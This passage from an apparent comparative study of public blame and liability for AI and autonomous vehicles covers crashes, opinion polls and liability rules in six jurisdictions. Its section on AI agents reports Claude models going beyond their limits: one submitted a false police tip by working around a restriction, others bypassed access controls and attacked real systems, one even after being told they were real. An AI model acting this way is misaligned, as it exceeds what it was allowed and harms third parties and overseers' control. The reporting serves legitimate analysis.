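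The pilot study of 300 people found some evidence of bias against autonomous cars in how participants divided fault, but none in their awards. The finding on fault agrees with the American judges' decisions and the finding on awards does not, although a study of that size could easily miss a difference in awards. Even the full results will not establish a difference between countries, because all the participants were in South Korea and the American judges read about a different accident. Giving the Korean cases to participants in the United States would allow a direct comparison.

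### Two deaths and two kinds of trial

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its road tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

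The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spread the responsibility more widely. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. It also listed as factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Like the prosecutors, people in the public comments that Zhai, Gao and colleagues analysed held the driver more responsible than the company.

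A case in Florida turned out differently for the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the SUV.

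In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation for Tesla's share of the harm and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver.

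The jury partly agreed with Tesla, putting most of the fault on McGee. This matches Awad and colleagues' laboratory finding that Americans blamed the human more than the car when both had made a mistake. But the punitive damages made Tesla's bill far larger than its third of the fault would suggest, so a study that measured only shares of fault would have missed most of the punishment.

American officials have disagreed about the verdict. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld it in February 2026. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn it (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If it declines, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a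 brief against the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to fit cars with safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

Companies worried about such verdicts before this one. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, concluded that makers of self-driving cars were right to fear the size and effects of their liability. Still, whether a car has Autopilot doesn't determine who is at fault. The NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that fatally crashed into a family's home in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

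### Crashes in Japan and China

A case in Japan resembles the one in Florida. In April 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a group of people who had stopped after an earlier accident on a motorway near Tokyo, killing one of them. The driver had dozed off. A court in Yokohama convicted the driver in 2020 and imposed a suspended prison sentence. The dead man's family sued Tesla in California, but the court there accepted Tesla's argument that the case belonged in Japan and dismissed it without deciding whether the company was at fault.

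In this case, the Japanese authorities punished the driver. An American jury made Tesla pay, although the theories about blaming organisations would lead us to expect more attention to the company in Japan than in the United States. This doesn't refute the theories, because the Yokohama court had to decide whether the driver had committed a crime, not how to divide the fault between the driver and Tesla.

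In China, a crash in March 2025 brought more criticism of the manufacturer. A Xiaomi SU7 with its driver-assistance system switched on reached roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing three students. According to a timeline Xiaomi published, the system was driving at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver then took over, but the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h a few seconds after the warning. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, promised that the company would not avoid its responsibility.

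Many people online blamed Xiaomi. They asked whether the warning had come too late, whether the doors could be opened after the crash and whether the company's advertising had made the system sound more capable than it was. The next month, China's industry ministry told all carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do, but it did not assign blame for the crash. The public reaction fits the prediction that people in China hold companies more responsible. However, the Chinese driver had only seconds to react, while the drivers in Arizona and Florida had been occupied with their phones. Americans might also have blamed the manufacturer if they had read about the same sequence of events.

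### AI agents on other organisations' systems

In the crashes, a human was at the wheel or supposed to be watching the road. Several incidents in 2026 were more like the bank story, because AI agents acted on outside computer systems without anyone choosing the particular action. Most of the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about this almost twelve weeks later. The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

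The police held the company responsible. Their statement mentioned grieving families and said that technology companies must prevent their systems "from submitting false information to law enforcement". Anthropic described the problem as the model's behaviour, mostly working around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing the model's training. These positions are compatible, since a company can think that its model misbehaved and still accept that it has to fix the problem. Anthropic was also the model's developer, deployer and user, so there was nobody else to blame.

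The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each of these agencies and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world effects as minimal.

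More serious incidents involved another organisation. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company attributed the models' internet access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet.

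Anyone judging these incidents could blame the partner that built the tests, the company that ran its models in them, or the model. A person who sincerely believed it was a simulation would have a good excuse, and under the path model the same belief should reduce blame for the AI. However, Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5 on a record of one incident, edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models stayed within their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

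Kneer and Christen warned that a manufacturer might encourage the public to blame the robot. Anthropic's reports describe both misconduct by Claude and the company's own errors, so they are not a clear example of this. It is unknown how the public in different countries divided the blame, since no one seems to have compared their reactions to these incidents.

### Why real cases cannot isolate culture

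The crashes in Florida and near Tokyo both involved a Tesla on Autopilot and an inattentive driver. The Florida case ended with a $243 million verdict against the company, and the Japanese case ended with the driver's conviction. The studies of organisations found that Americans tend to blame individuals and Japanese people tend to blame organisations, which is the opposite of what these two outcomes might suggest.

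But each court had to decide a different question. The Florida jury could divide fault by percentages and award punitive damages against Tesla, while the Yokohama judges could only convict or acquit the driver. Prosecutors in Arizona also pursued the driver and not the company. The American cases suggest that who is held responsible depends at least as much on the type of proceeding as on the country.

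Settlements also hide some of the evidence. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, so no jury decided the company's share of the fault. McGee settled with the victims too, but Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer, so its case reached a jury. Public verdicts come from disputes in which at least one side refused a deal. How often that happens depends on the cost of a trial and the size of awards in each country.

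People judge a crash by what they have heard about it. In Arizona, the police released a video of Vasquez looking down within days of the crash, long before the safety board reported on Uber's failings. In China, the first detailed timeline came from Xiaomi itself. Newspapers may also frame events according to local habits, as Menon and colleagues found when they compared American and Japanese coverage of rogue traders. A survey taken after each crash would therefore have mixed differences in people's attitudes to blame with differences in what they knew, and no statistical adjustment could separate the two with only one crash per country.

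## Surveys of public opinion and acceptance of deployment

Pollsters can put the same question to people in many countries at once, which avoids the main problem with using real crashes as evidence. They also reach far more people than most experiments on blame. But they have mostly asked whether people trust AI and who should regulate it, and rarely whom people would blame when it causes harm.

### Blame, payment and regulation

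The word "responsible" is as ambiguous in polls as in experiments. When asked who should be responsible for AI, some people may name whoever they would blame for harm, others may name whoever should pay for it, and still others whoever should set the rules.

A British YouGov poll comes close to measuring blame separately for AI systems, developers and users. After reports that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked who should be held most accountable. Most respondents (56 per cent) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14 per cent chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent the government and 7 per cent the company whose systems were breached. Another 14 per cent didn't know. These figures add up to 99 per cent, so either the AI itself was not an option or almost nobody chose it.

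When asked what rules they wanted, 64 per cent of respondents supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes, 61 per cent supported stricter government regulation of testing, and only 24 per cent favoured self-regulation by the industry. At least 8 per cent therefore wanted companies to be liable but did not name the AI company as the most accountable party in this case.

"Responsible" can also refer to a duty to prevent harm, which contributes to blame under the path model but is not the same thing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from various countries rated who was responsible for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for developers of general-purpose AI models was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments and other regulators scored about as high for most risks, and the people exposed to the harm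 usually scored 2 or 3. The experts did not all interpret the question the same way, since some were thinking of harm to people and others of harm to AI systems.

The format of a question matters too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants to rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, from a wrong homework answer to a deliberate misinformation campaign. A participant who blames only the person running the campaign must still rank the other two. The ranking also treats the developer and the deployer as one party, so it would be little help in testing theories about who answers for an organisation.

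### A poll on blame in Britain and the United States

A search found only one poll that asked about blame in more than one country. YouGov (2022) asked 3,110 British adults in January 2022 who would be "mostly to blame" if a self-driving car caused an accident in autonomous mode, and it also polled 2,000 Americans. The last two columns of the table leave out people who said they didn't know.

| Who is mostly to blame | Britain | US | Britain, decided only | US, decided only |
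|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in control of the car | 37% | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| Company that made the car | 38% | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Don't know | 23% | 12% | – | – |

YouGov reported that Britons were "substantially less likely" than Americans to hold the person in control responsible. The gap is 9 percentage points in the full samples but only about 4 among people who gave an opinion, because many more Britons were undecided. A 4-point gap is still slightly larger than chance would normally produce in samples this large. But leaving out the undecided assumes that they would have split like everyone else, and YouGov used a different polling service in each country.

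The question is also oddly framed, because the car is driving itself and has caused the accident, yet one of the answers refers to "the person in control". Some respondents may have imagined a driver who was supposed to be supervising. This could explain why nearly half of Americans chose the person, even though participants in the driving experiments mostly blamed the car or its maker when the machine drove alone.

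### What the large international surveys measured

The widest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

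For its main question about institutions, respondents said whether they agreed that AI systems "should be regulated by" each of several bodies. They could agree for as many bodies as they liked.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree |
|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% |
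| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% |

The countries differed more over whether existing regulation is adequate than over whether AI needs regulating. A majority thought that AI needed regulating in every country except India (48 per cent), and the share was highest in Finland (86 per cent). The share who agreed that current laws and safeguards are adequate ranged from 73 per cent in India and 69 per cent in China to 33 per cent in Germany and Britain, 29 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in Japan. Few of these answers can have been based on knowledge of the law, because 83 per cent of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country.

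On the item closest to blame, about 82 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it were clear who is accountable when something goes wrong. This does not show whom they want to be accountable. The seven other safeguards on the list, such as staff training and a right to opt out, drew between 74 and 86 per cent, so the result also does not show that accountability is especially important.

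Other international projects have focused on hopes and worries. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer 496 covered attitudes to automated driving in 28 countries in September 2019, according to Connected Automated Driving's *A report on expectations and concerns of connected and automated driving* (2020). The first round of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues on AI* (2025) was about people's fears, dreams and hopes for AI. *Public opinion on automated driving*, an older international survey, found that people worried most about hacking and misuse, and also about legal issues and safety.

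### Whether enthusiastic countries blame AI less

National attitudes to AI differ a great deal. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. The share who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks ranged from 74 per cent in Nigeria to 30 per cent in Australia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Ipsos AI Monitor among other surveys, describes people in Southeast Asia as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

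No survey has measured both enthusiasm for AI and blame for the harm it causes in enough countries to test whether, as one might expect, people in more enthusiastic countries blame AI less. However, the attitudes that Gillespie and colleagues recorded can be compared with the results of experiments on blame. The table shows the percentage of people who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks.

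| Experiment | Attitudes to AI | Result | Do enthusiasts blame AI less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a mine | Japan 41%, US 35% | Extra blame for a robot that let four die was larger in Japan, but not reliably | No |
| AI pilot's war crime | Japan 41%, Germany 37%, US 35% | The AI was excused most in Germany and least in the US, but not reliably | Unclear |
| Robot answering questions about prescriptions | South Korea 49%, US 35% | Koreans reacted more harshly | No, though nobody measured blame |
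| Passengers in driverless cars and taxis | China 69%, South Korea 49% | The Chinese put more responsibility on companies and taxi drivers, and less on passengers | No, as far as companies stand in for the AI |
| Blogger who publishes a chatbot's disinformation | China 69%, UK 37%, US 35% | Using a chatbot added to the blogger's blame only in the UK | Cannot tell, because nobody rated the chatbot |

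The comparison shows no sign that people in countries more enthusiastic about AI are more lenient in assigning blame, but it is crude. The experiments measured different things, mostly several years before the survey, and attitudes can change quickly. In Brazil, the share of people who think the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 71 to 44 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

Five or six countries would be too few to test whether attitudes correlate with blame. With five countries, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. With 47, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4, if it measured each country's average well. Gillespie and colleagues could therefore run a reasonable test by adding one story about an AI accident to their next survey, with separate blame ratings for the AI, the developer, the deployer and the user.

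### What national averages hide

Even a strong correlation between countries would not show how individuals think. Inferring one from the other is known as the ecological fallacy. In the Melbourne data, 37 per cent of people in advanced economies consider current AI laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 55 per cent in emerging economies. This does not mean that richer people are less satisfied, because 69 per cent of high earners thought the rules were adequate, compared with only 28 per cent of low earners.

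Both can be true because countries differ in much besides income. People in emerging economies were also more likely to report some training in AI (50 against 32 per cent), and people with training were more positive. For blame, too, a pattern between countries may not hold among individuals within them, and vice versa. If enthusiastic countries blamed AI less, enthusiastic people within each country might still blame it more, perhaps because they had expected more of it.

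Averages also make countries look more uniform than they are. In the survey, 69 per cent of people in China and 35 per cent in the United States think the benefits outweigh the risks, one of the widest gaps between large countries. Yet if we picked one person at random from each country, the two would give the same answer about 44 per cent of the time, and the American would be the more favourable in about one pair in nine. The same caution applies to the groups of countries in the Moral Machine study.

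### Whether liability affects willingness to use AI

Some people say they would avoid a machine if they had to answer for what it did. The Shop, a car accessories trade magazine, reports a consumer survey in which 35 per cent would not buy a vehicle with self-driving features if the driver were liable for a crash. If their car already had such features, 41 per cent would rarely or never use them. These answers probably overstate the effect, because the questions drew attention to liability and people may forget about it when choosing a car. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* (2026) reports that one person in seven in Britain fears that an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame the agent's designer instead. If so few people worry about this, fear of liability cannot yet be keeping many people from using agents.

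Liu, Du and Li (2021), in *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*, varied who was held liable. Their 1,524 participants read about a crash like the one in Arizona, caused jointly by a distracted driver and a faulty driving system. Participants first chose whether the driver should bear all, most, half, less than half or none of the legal liability, with the manufacturer bearing the rest. Slightly more than half chose all or most. The researchers then told each participant that one of these five divisions, selected at random, had been imposed. Finally, participants judged how fair the decision was and how acceptable the crash was, and said whether they trusted automated cars and would buy one.

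People responded more negatively when the imposed division of liability differed from the one they had chosen, whether it put too much on the driver or the manufacturer. The response was more negative when it put too much on the driver.

Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, report a survey in China with the same design and number of participants, so the paper is apparently a second analysis of the same data rather than a replication. They found that excessive liability for the driver reduced people's intention to buy an automated car, while excessive liability for the manufacturer had no significant effect. In their statistical model, people who thought the driver had been treated too harshly trusted the cars less, felt more negative and found the crash less acceptable, which accounted for the effect on their intention to buy.

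These results are only partly protected by randomisation. The researchers randomly assigned the imposed division but not the one participants preferred, and whether the driver got "too much" depends on both. If all five divisions were equally likely, the chances were as follows.

| Liability the participant wanted for the driver | Driver gets more than that | Driver gets the same | Driver gets less |
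|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Most | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Half | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Smaller part | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| None | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Most of the people who saw the driver given too large a share had therefore wanted the manufacturer to pay, and they may have distrusted automated cars from the start. A fair comparison has to be between people who wanted the same division but were told of different ones.

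It is also unclear why excessive liability for the driver would put people off. People thinking of buying the car may fear the cost of being liable themselves, or they may dislike an unfair decision and hold it against the technology. The feelings that Paschalidis and colleagues measured fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

A brief search found no newer experiment that varied who would be liable and then measured willingness to ride in a robotaxi. Passengers have less reason than drivers to fear liability, though participants in China and South Korea held even taxi passengers partly responsible. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about robotaxis already in service, shows that the level of acceptance depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. More than 80 per cent of respondents were willing to try one and 59 per cent planned to use them regularly, but only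 36 per cent would keep using them often if the fare matched or slightly exceeded that of an ordinary taxi. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) surveys fire service personnel on acceptance and responsibility. They would work with such a vehicle and might be blamed for its mistakes, so patients' views could differ.

### Distrust, blame and the fear of blame

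If people who reject AI also blame it more, their distrust may be causing the blame. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes another study by Liu and colleagues, in which participants blamed an automated system and its manufacturer more than a human driver for a crash. They also judged the crash to be more severe and thought the victim should get more compensation. The suggested reason is that such crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, and anger makes people blame more. That is plausible, but the experiment varied who was driving, not how people felt about automation beforehand, so it did not test whether distrust causes blame.

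The influence could also run in the opposite direction, if people avoid AI because they expect to be blamed for what it does. Or one belief could explain both blame and avoidance. Someone who thinks driverless cars are unsafe has a reason to blame the company that sells them and a reason not to ride in one. Blame for a company can also make people more willing to use its product, if they think it means someone else will pay for any harm.

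Surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether confidence in laws and institutions leads people to trust and accept AI. Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which this confidence strongly predicts trust in AI (a coefficient of 0.62), and trust in turn predicts acceptance (0.43). They describe confidence and trust as drivers, but they assumed the direction of causation. Most respondents knew of no law on AI, so many may have called the laws adequate because they already trusted the technology. Part of the link between confidence and trust may also come from overlapping questions, because confidence that companies will use AI in the public interest is close to trust in AI itself.

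To test whether distrust produces blame, researchers could give half their participants good news about a car's safety record and then show everyone the same crash. If trust affects blame, the news should change how much participants blame the car. It might also change how much they blame the passenger, who has more excuse for riding in a car with a good record, so participants would need to rate each party separately.

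To test whether fear of blame explains lower support, researchers could use a design like Liu and colleagues' but ask some participants whether they would buy the car and others whether they would allow it on the streets where they walk. Only the buyers would risk being held liable as drivers. If driver liability lowered support just as much among pedestrians, unfairness would be a better explanation than fear.

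Researchers could test the effect of liability law outside the laboratory by surveying the same people in two similar countries before and after one of them makes manufacturers liable, to see whether use of self-driving cars rises faster there. A robotaxi company could run a cheaper trial by promising a random half of its customers that it will cover every claim arising from a crash, then comparing how many rides each half takes.

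## Liability rules and how well they fit public blame

In some countries, the law requires an insurer or the car's owner to compensate the victim even if nobody was careless. A robotaxi company that promised to cover every claim would be giving its customers the same protection by contract. The party that pays may therefore not be the one people blame.

Under fault liability, a victim has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, usually because it chose to run the risk and profits from it. Product liability is a form of strict liability for manufacturers, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. Compulsory insurance makes sure there is money to pay claims, for example by requiring every car owner to hold a policy. Most countries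 combine all four.

### A robotaxi with no driver injures a pedestrian

Suppose a taxi company owns a car that drives itself using another firm's software. The car hits a pedestrian crossing on a green light. Her leg is broken, and the injury costs her $100,000. The only person in the car is a passenger in the back, reading a phone.

*Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, compares the rules for automated cars in the EU, the United States and China. It finds that the three are converging on holding manufacturers liable for defects and having motor insurers pay first. The details differ considerably, especially at Level 3, where the car can hand control back to a human. Driverless taxis avoid that problem because they have no driver to take over.

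American liability law varies by state. In California, nobody has to pay the pedestrian until someone settles or loses in court. The state requires driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance or another financial guarantee, but she generally cannot sue the insurer directly at the start. She can sue the taxi company for negligence if she can prove it was careless, for example by ignoring a known fault. She can also sue the developer and the carmaker over a defective design without proving carelessness. One way is to show that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

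In California, if several defendants are liable, an injured person can collect all their medical costs and lost wages from any one of them, but each defendant pays only its own share for pain and suffering. Since January 2026, a state statute has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

In Germany, the taxi company is strictly liable as the car's keeper (the person or firm that runs it), and the pedestrian can claim directly from its insurer. She has to prove only that the car injured her and what the injury cost. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who monitors the driverless car from elsewhere and is liable if careless.

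She or the insurer can then pursue the manufacturers under product liability law. Germany's new law on this applies from 9 December 2026 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). It implements the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (reproduced in the online legal collection Lexaris), which counts software as a product. The developer is therefore liable for defective driving software, just as the carmaker is for defective brakes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the pedestrian can sue the importer instead.

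Under the directive, she has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, if the car broke a relevant safety rule or if it obviously malfunctioned. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

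The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December, so the old rules still apply to robotaxis already on German roads. Other EU countries are less ready. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

**United Kingdom.** Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the car's insurer pays if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else liable to her, such as the developer. This rule covers only vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Authorisation under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace the list, but the insurer will still pay first, as HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) explains.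 Ministers are still completing the detailed regulations, which Simmons & Simmons expects during 2026 and 2027 (*Liability to Licensing*).

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that London's first robotaxi service has a licence that requires a human on board, and that it did not use the permit route for driverless taxis that the government opened in May 2026. Under the 2018 Act, a car is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it, so if one of these taxis hit the pedestrian, she would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The human in the driver's seat could be the one accused of carelessness.

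In China, the compulsory motor insurer pays first, up to a fixed limit. Cities differ on who pays the rest, and Roussou and colleagues found no uniform national rule for automated cars. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Wuhan and Shanghai's Pudong district tend to make the operating company liable, while in Beijing liability depends on whether the automated system was switched on.

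**Japan.** Compulsory insurance covers ordinary injuries up to 1.2 million yen, far less than $100,000, and the taxi company is liable for the rest. Under a 1955 statute, whoever operates a car for their own benefit must compensate an injured person unless they prove that nobody on their side was careless, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. A company whose software steered a car into a pedestrian could hardly prove all of this, so its liability is close to strict. A transport ministry panel concluded in 2018 that the rule should remain during the transition to automated driving. After paying, the taxi company or its insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturers, but it has to prove a defect.

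**South Korea.** The main rule closely resembles Japan's, and the taxi company's insurer pays first. A 2020 amendment lets an insurer that has paid for an automated car's accident recover the money from whoever is legally responsible for the defect that caused it. The amendment also set up a committee to investigate automated-car accidents, which should make defects easier to prove.

| | Who pays first | Who can be pursued afterwards | What the pedestrian must prove for the first payment |
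|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody until a settlement or judgment | Taxi company, developer, carmaker | Carelessness or a defect |
| Germany | Taxi company's insurer | Developer, carmaker, technical supervisor | The car injured her |
| United Kingdom | Insurer, if the car is listed or authorised | Anyone else liable, such as the developer | The car caused the accident while driving itself |
| China | Compulsory insurer, then owner or operator | Manufacturer, if there was a defect | The car injured her |
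| Japan | Compulsory insurer, then taxi company | Manufacturer, if there was a defect | The car injured her |
| South Korea | Taxi company's insurer | Manufacturer, if there was a defect | The car injured her |

Germany, Japan and South Korea all make the operator pay with little or no regard to fault, and California is the exception, so the difference in these rules is not between East and West.

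### An AI agent deletes a client's files

The law is much less settled when an AI agent damages someone's data. Suppose a small IT firm uses an agent to free up space on its clients' computers, and the agent deletes files it should have kept, including a family's photographs and a shop's customer orders.

Under the EU directive, only the family can claim from the agent's developer, because the directive protects natural persons and covers the loss of data only if the data is not used for professional purposes. The developer could not exclude this liability by contract, and it could not pay the family less on the grounds that the IT firm was also careless. A court might reduce the payment if the family was itself at fault.

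The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. This is often easy to argue for a car that hits someone on a crossing, but harder for an agent that was instructed to delete files. The court can consider how the developer presented the agent, what uses were foreseeable and whether the agent kept learning after release. Nicolas expects that judges will have to work out when software errors justify compensation.

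The shop has to sue the IT firm for breach of contract, or prove that the firm or the developer was careless. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on fault by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation in some cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. One committee of the European Parliament had already called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

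Under German contract law, a business answers for the faults of employees and other helpers it uses to perform a contract. Scholars dispute whether this rule covers AI agents, because an agent cannot be at fault in the legal sense. If it doesn't, a shop harmed by its IT firm's agent has to find a mistake by a human at the firm, such as failing to make a backup before starting the agent.

Outside the EU, both clients could have the same problem as the shop. Product liability law in Britain, Japan and South Korea covers physical goods, so it probably doesn't apply to a cloud-based agent. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether such software is a product. American courts have also disagreed, and they often refuse compensation for purely financial losses unless the claim is based on contract. California's ban on blaming the AI would apply in a suit against the IT firm or the developer, but the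 clients would still need a legal basis for their claim. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets transparency and safety duties, and Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use. Neither law specifies who must compensate a client for deleted files.

In all six places, the IT firm's contract with the developer may therefore matter more than any statute on AI, and such contracts often cap what the developer owes. None of the six has an equivalent of compulsory motor insurance for AI agents, so a small IT firm that loses in court may be unable to pay.

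### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

Colorado has passed a rule for dividing fault between the companies behind an AI system, but it would not help the shop. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the rule only to discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system materially influenced. The governor signed the law in May to replace the state's earlier AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it.

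Suppose an employer in Denver uses a hiring system that rejects women. A court divides the fault between the employer (the deployer) and the developer according to how much each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the employer had used a tool sold for planning shifts to choose staff, the developer would not be liable under this rule. The contract between the two companies generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination.

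This rule fits the intuitions that Lima and colleagues recorded in the United States. Their participants blamed the developer and the deployer of a sexist hiring system almost equally, so if jurors divided fault the same way, each company would pay about half. The Colorado rule also doesn't let jurors assign fault to the AI. Any share they would have given it has to go to one of the two companies, because the law does not let courts shift it to the rejected applicant unless existing law already allowed that.

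### Making the AI itself liable

Another way to deal with blame for the AI is to make it a legal person that victims can sue. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating the status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Supporters of such proposals point to companies, which can own property and pay damages although they have no body or feelings. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

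Personhood would help a victim only if the AI had money. In the earlier $100,000 case, the juror assigned 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the user and 10% to the AI. If each party paid only its own share and the AI owned nothing, the victim would lose $10,000. Developers might prefer this arrangement, because they could put their riskiest agents into legal persons with few assets.

A law could require every AI system with legal personhood to carry insurance. It is unclear what personhood would add in ordinary cases, though, because the British rule for automated cars already provides insured compensation without making the car a person. The proposal has more appeal for an agent that keeps running after its operator has disappeared, since there may be nobody else to sue. Even then, someone would need to have paid for the insurance beforehand, and a compensation fund could serve the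 same purpose.

A judgment against software would also do little for people who want to see a culprit punished. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires something that can suffer, the judgment would leave Danaher's retribution gap open.

### Where the rules and public blame diverge

Many people, including about a third of the American mock jurors, blame the AI, which cannot pay compensation. British law deals with this problem for cars. When a court reduces compensation because the victim was careless, the 2018 Act makes it treat the car's behaviour as the fault of the insurer or owner who must pay, so the car's share of the fault always falls on someone who can pay. German, Japanese and Korean law achieve much the same by making the operator liable for what the car does. California's new statute stops a company from blaming the AI in its defence, but it doesn't prevent jurors from shifting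 the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes a narrow change to American law for this reason. Anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect everything she is owed from any one of them. In the case with the 60–30–10 split, if the jury moved the AI's 10 points to a user with no money, the victim would collect $100,000 from the company under this rule instead of $60,000.

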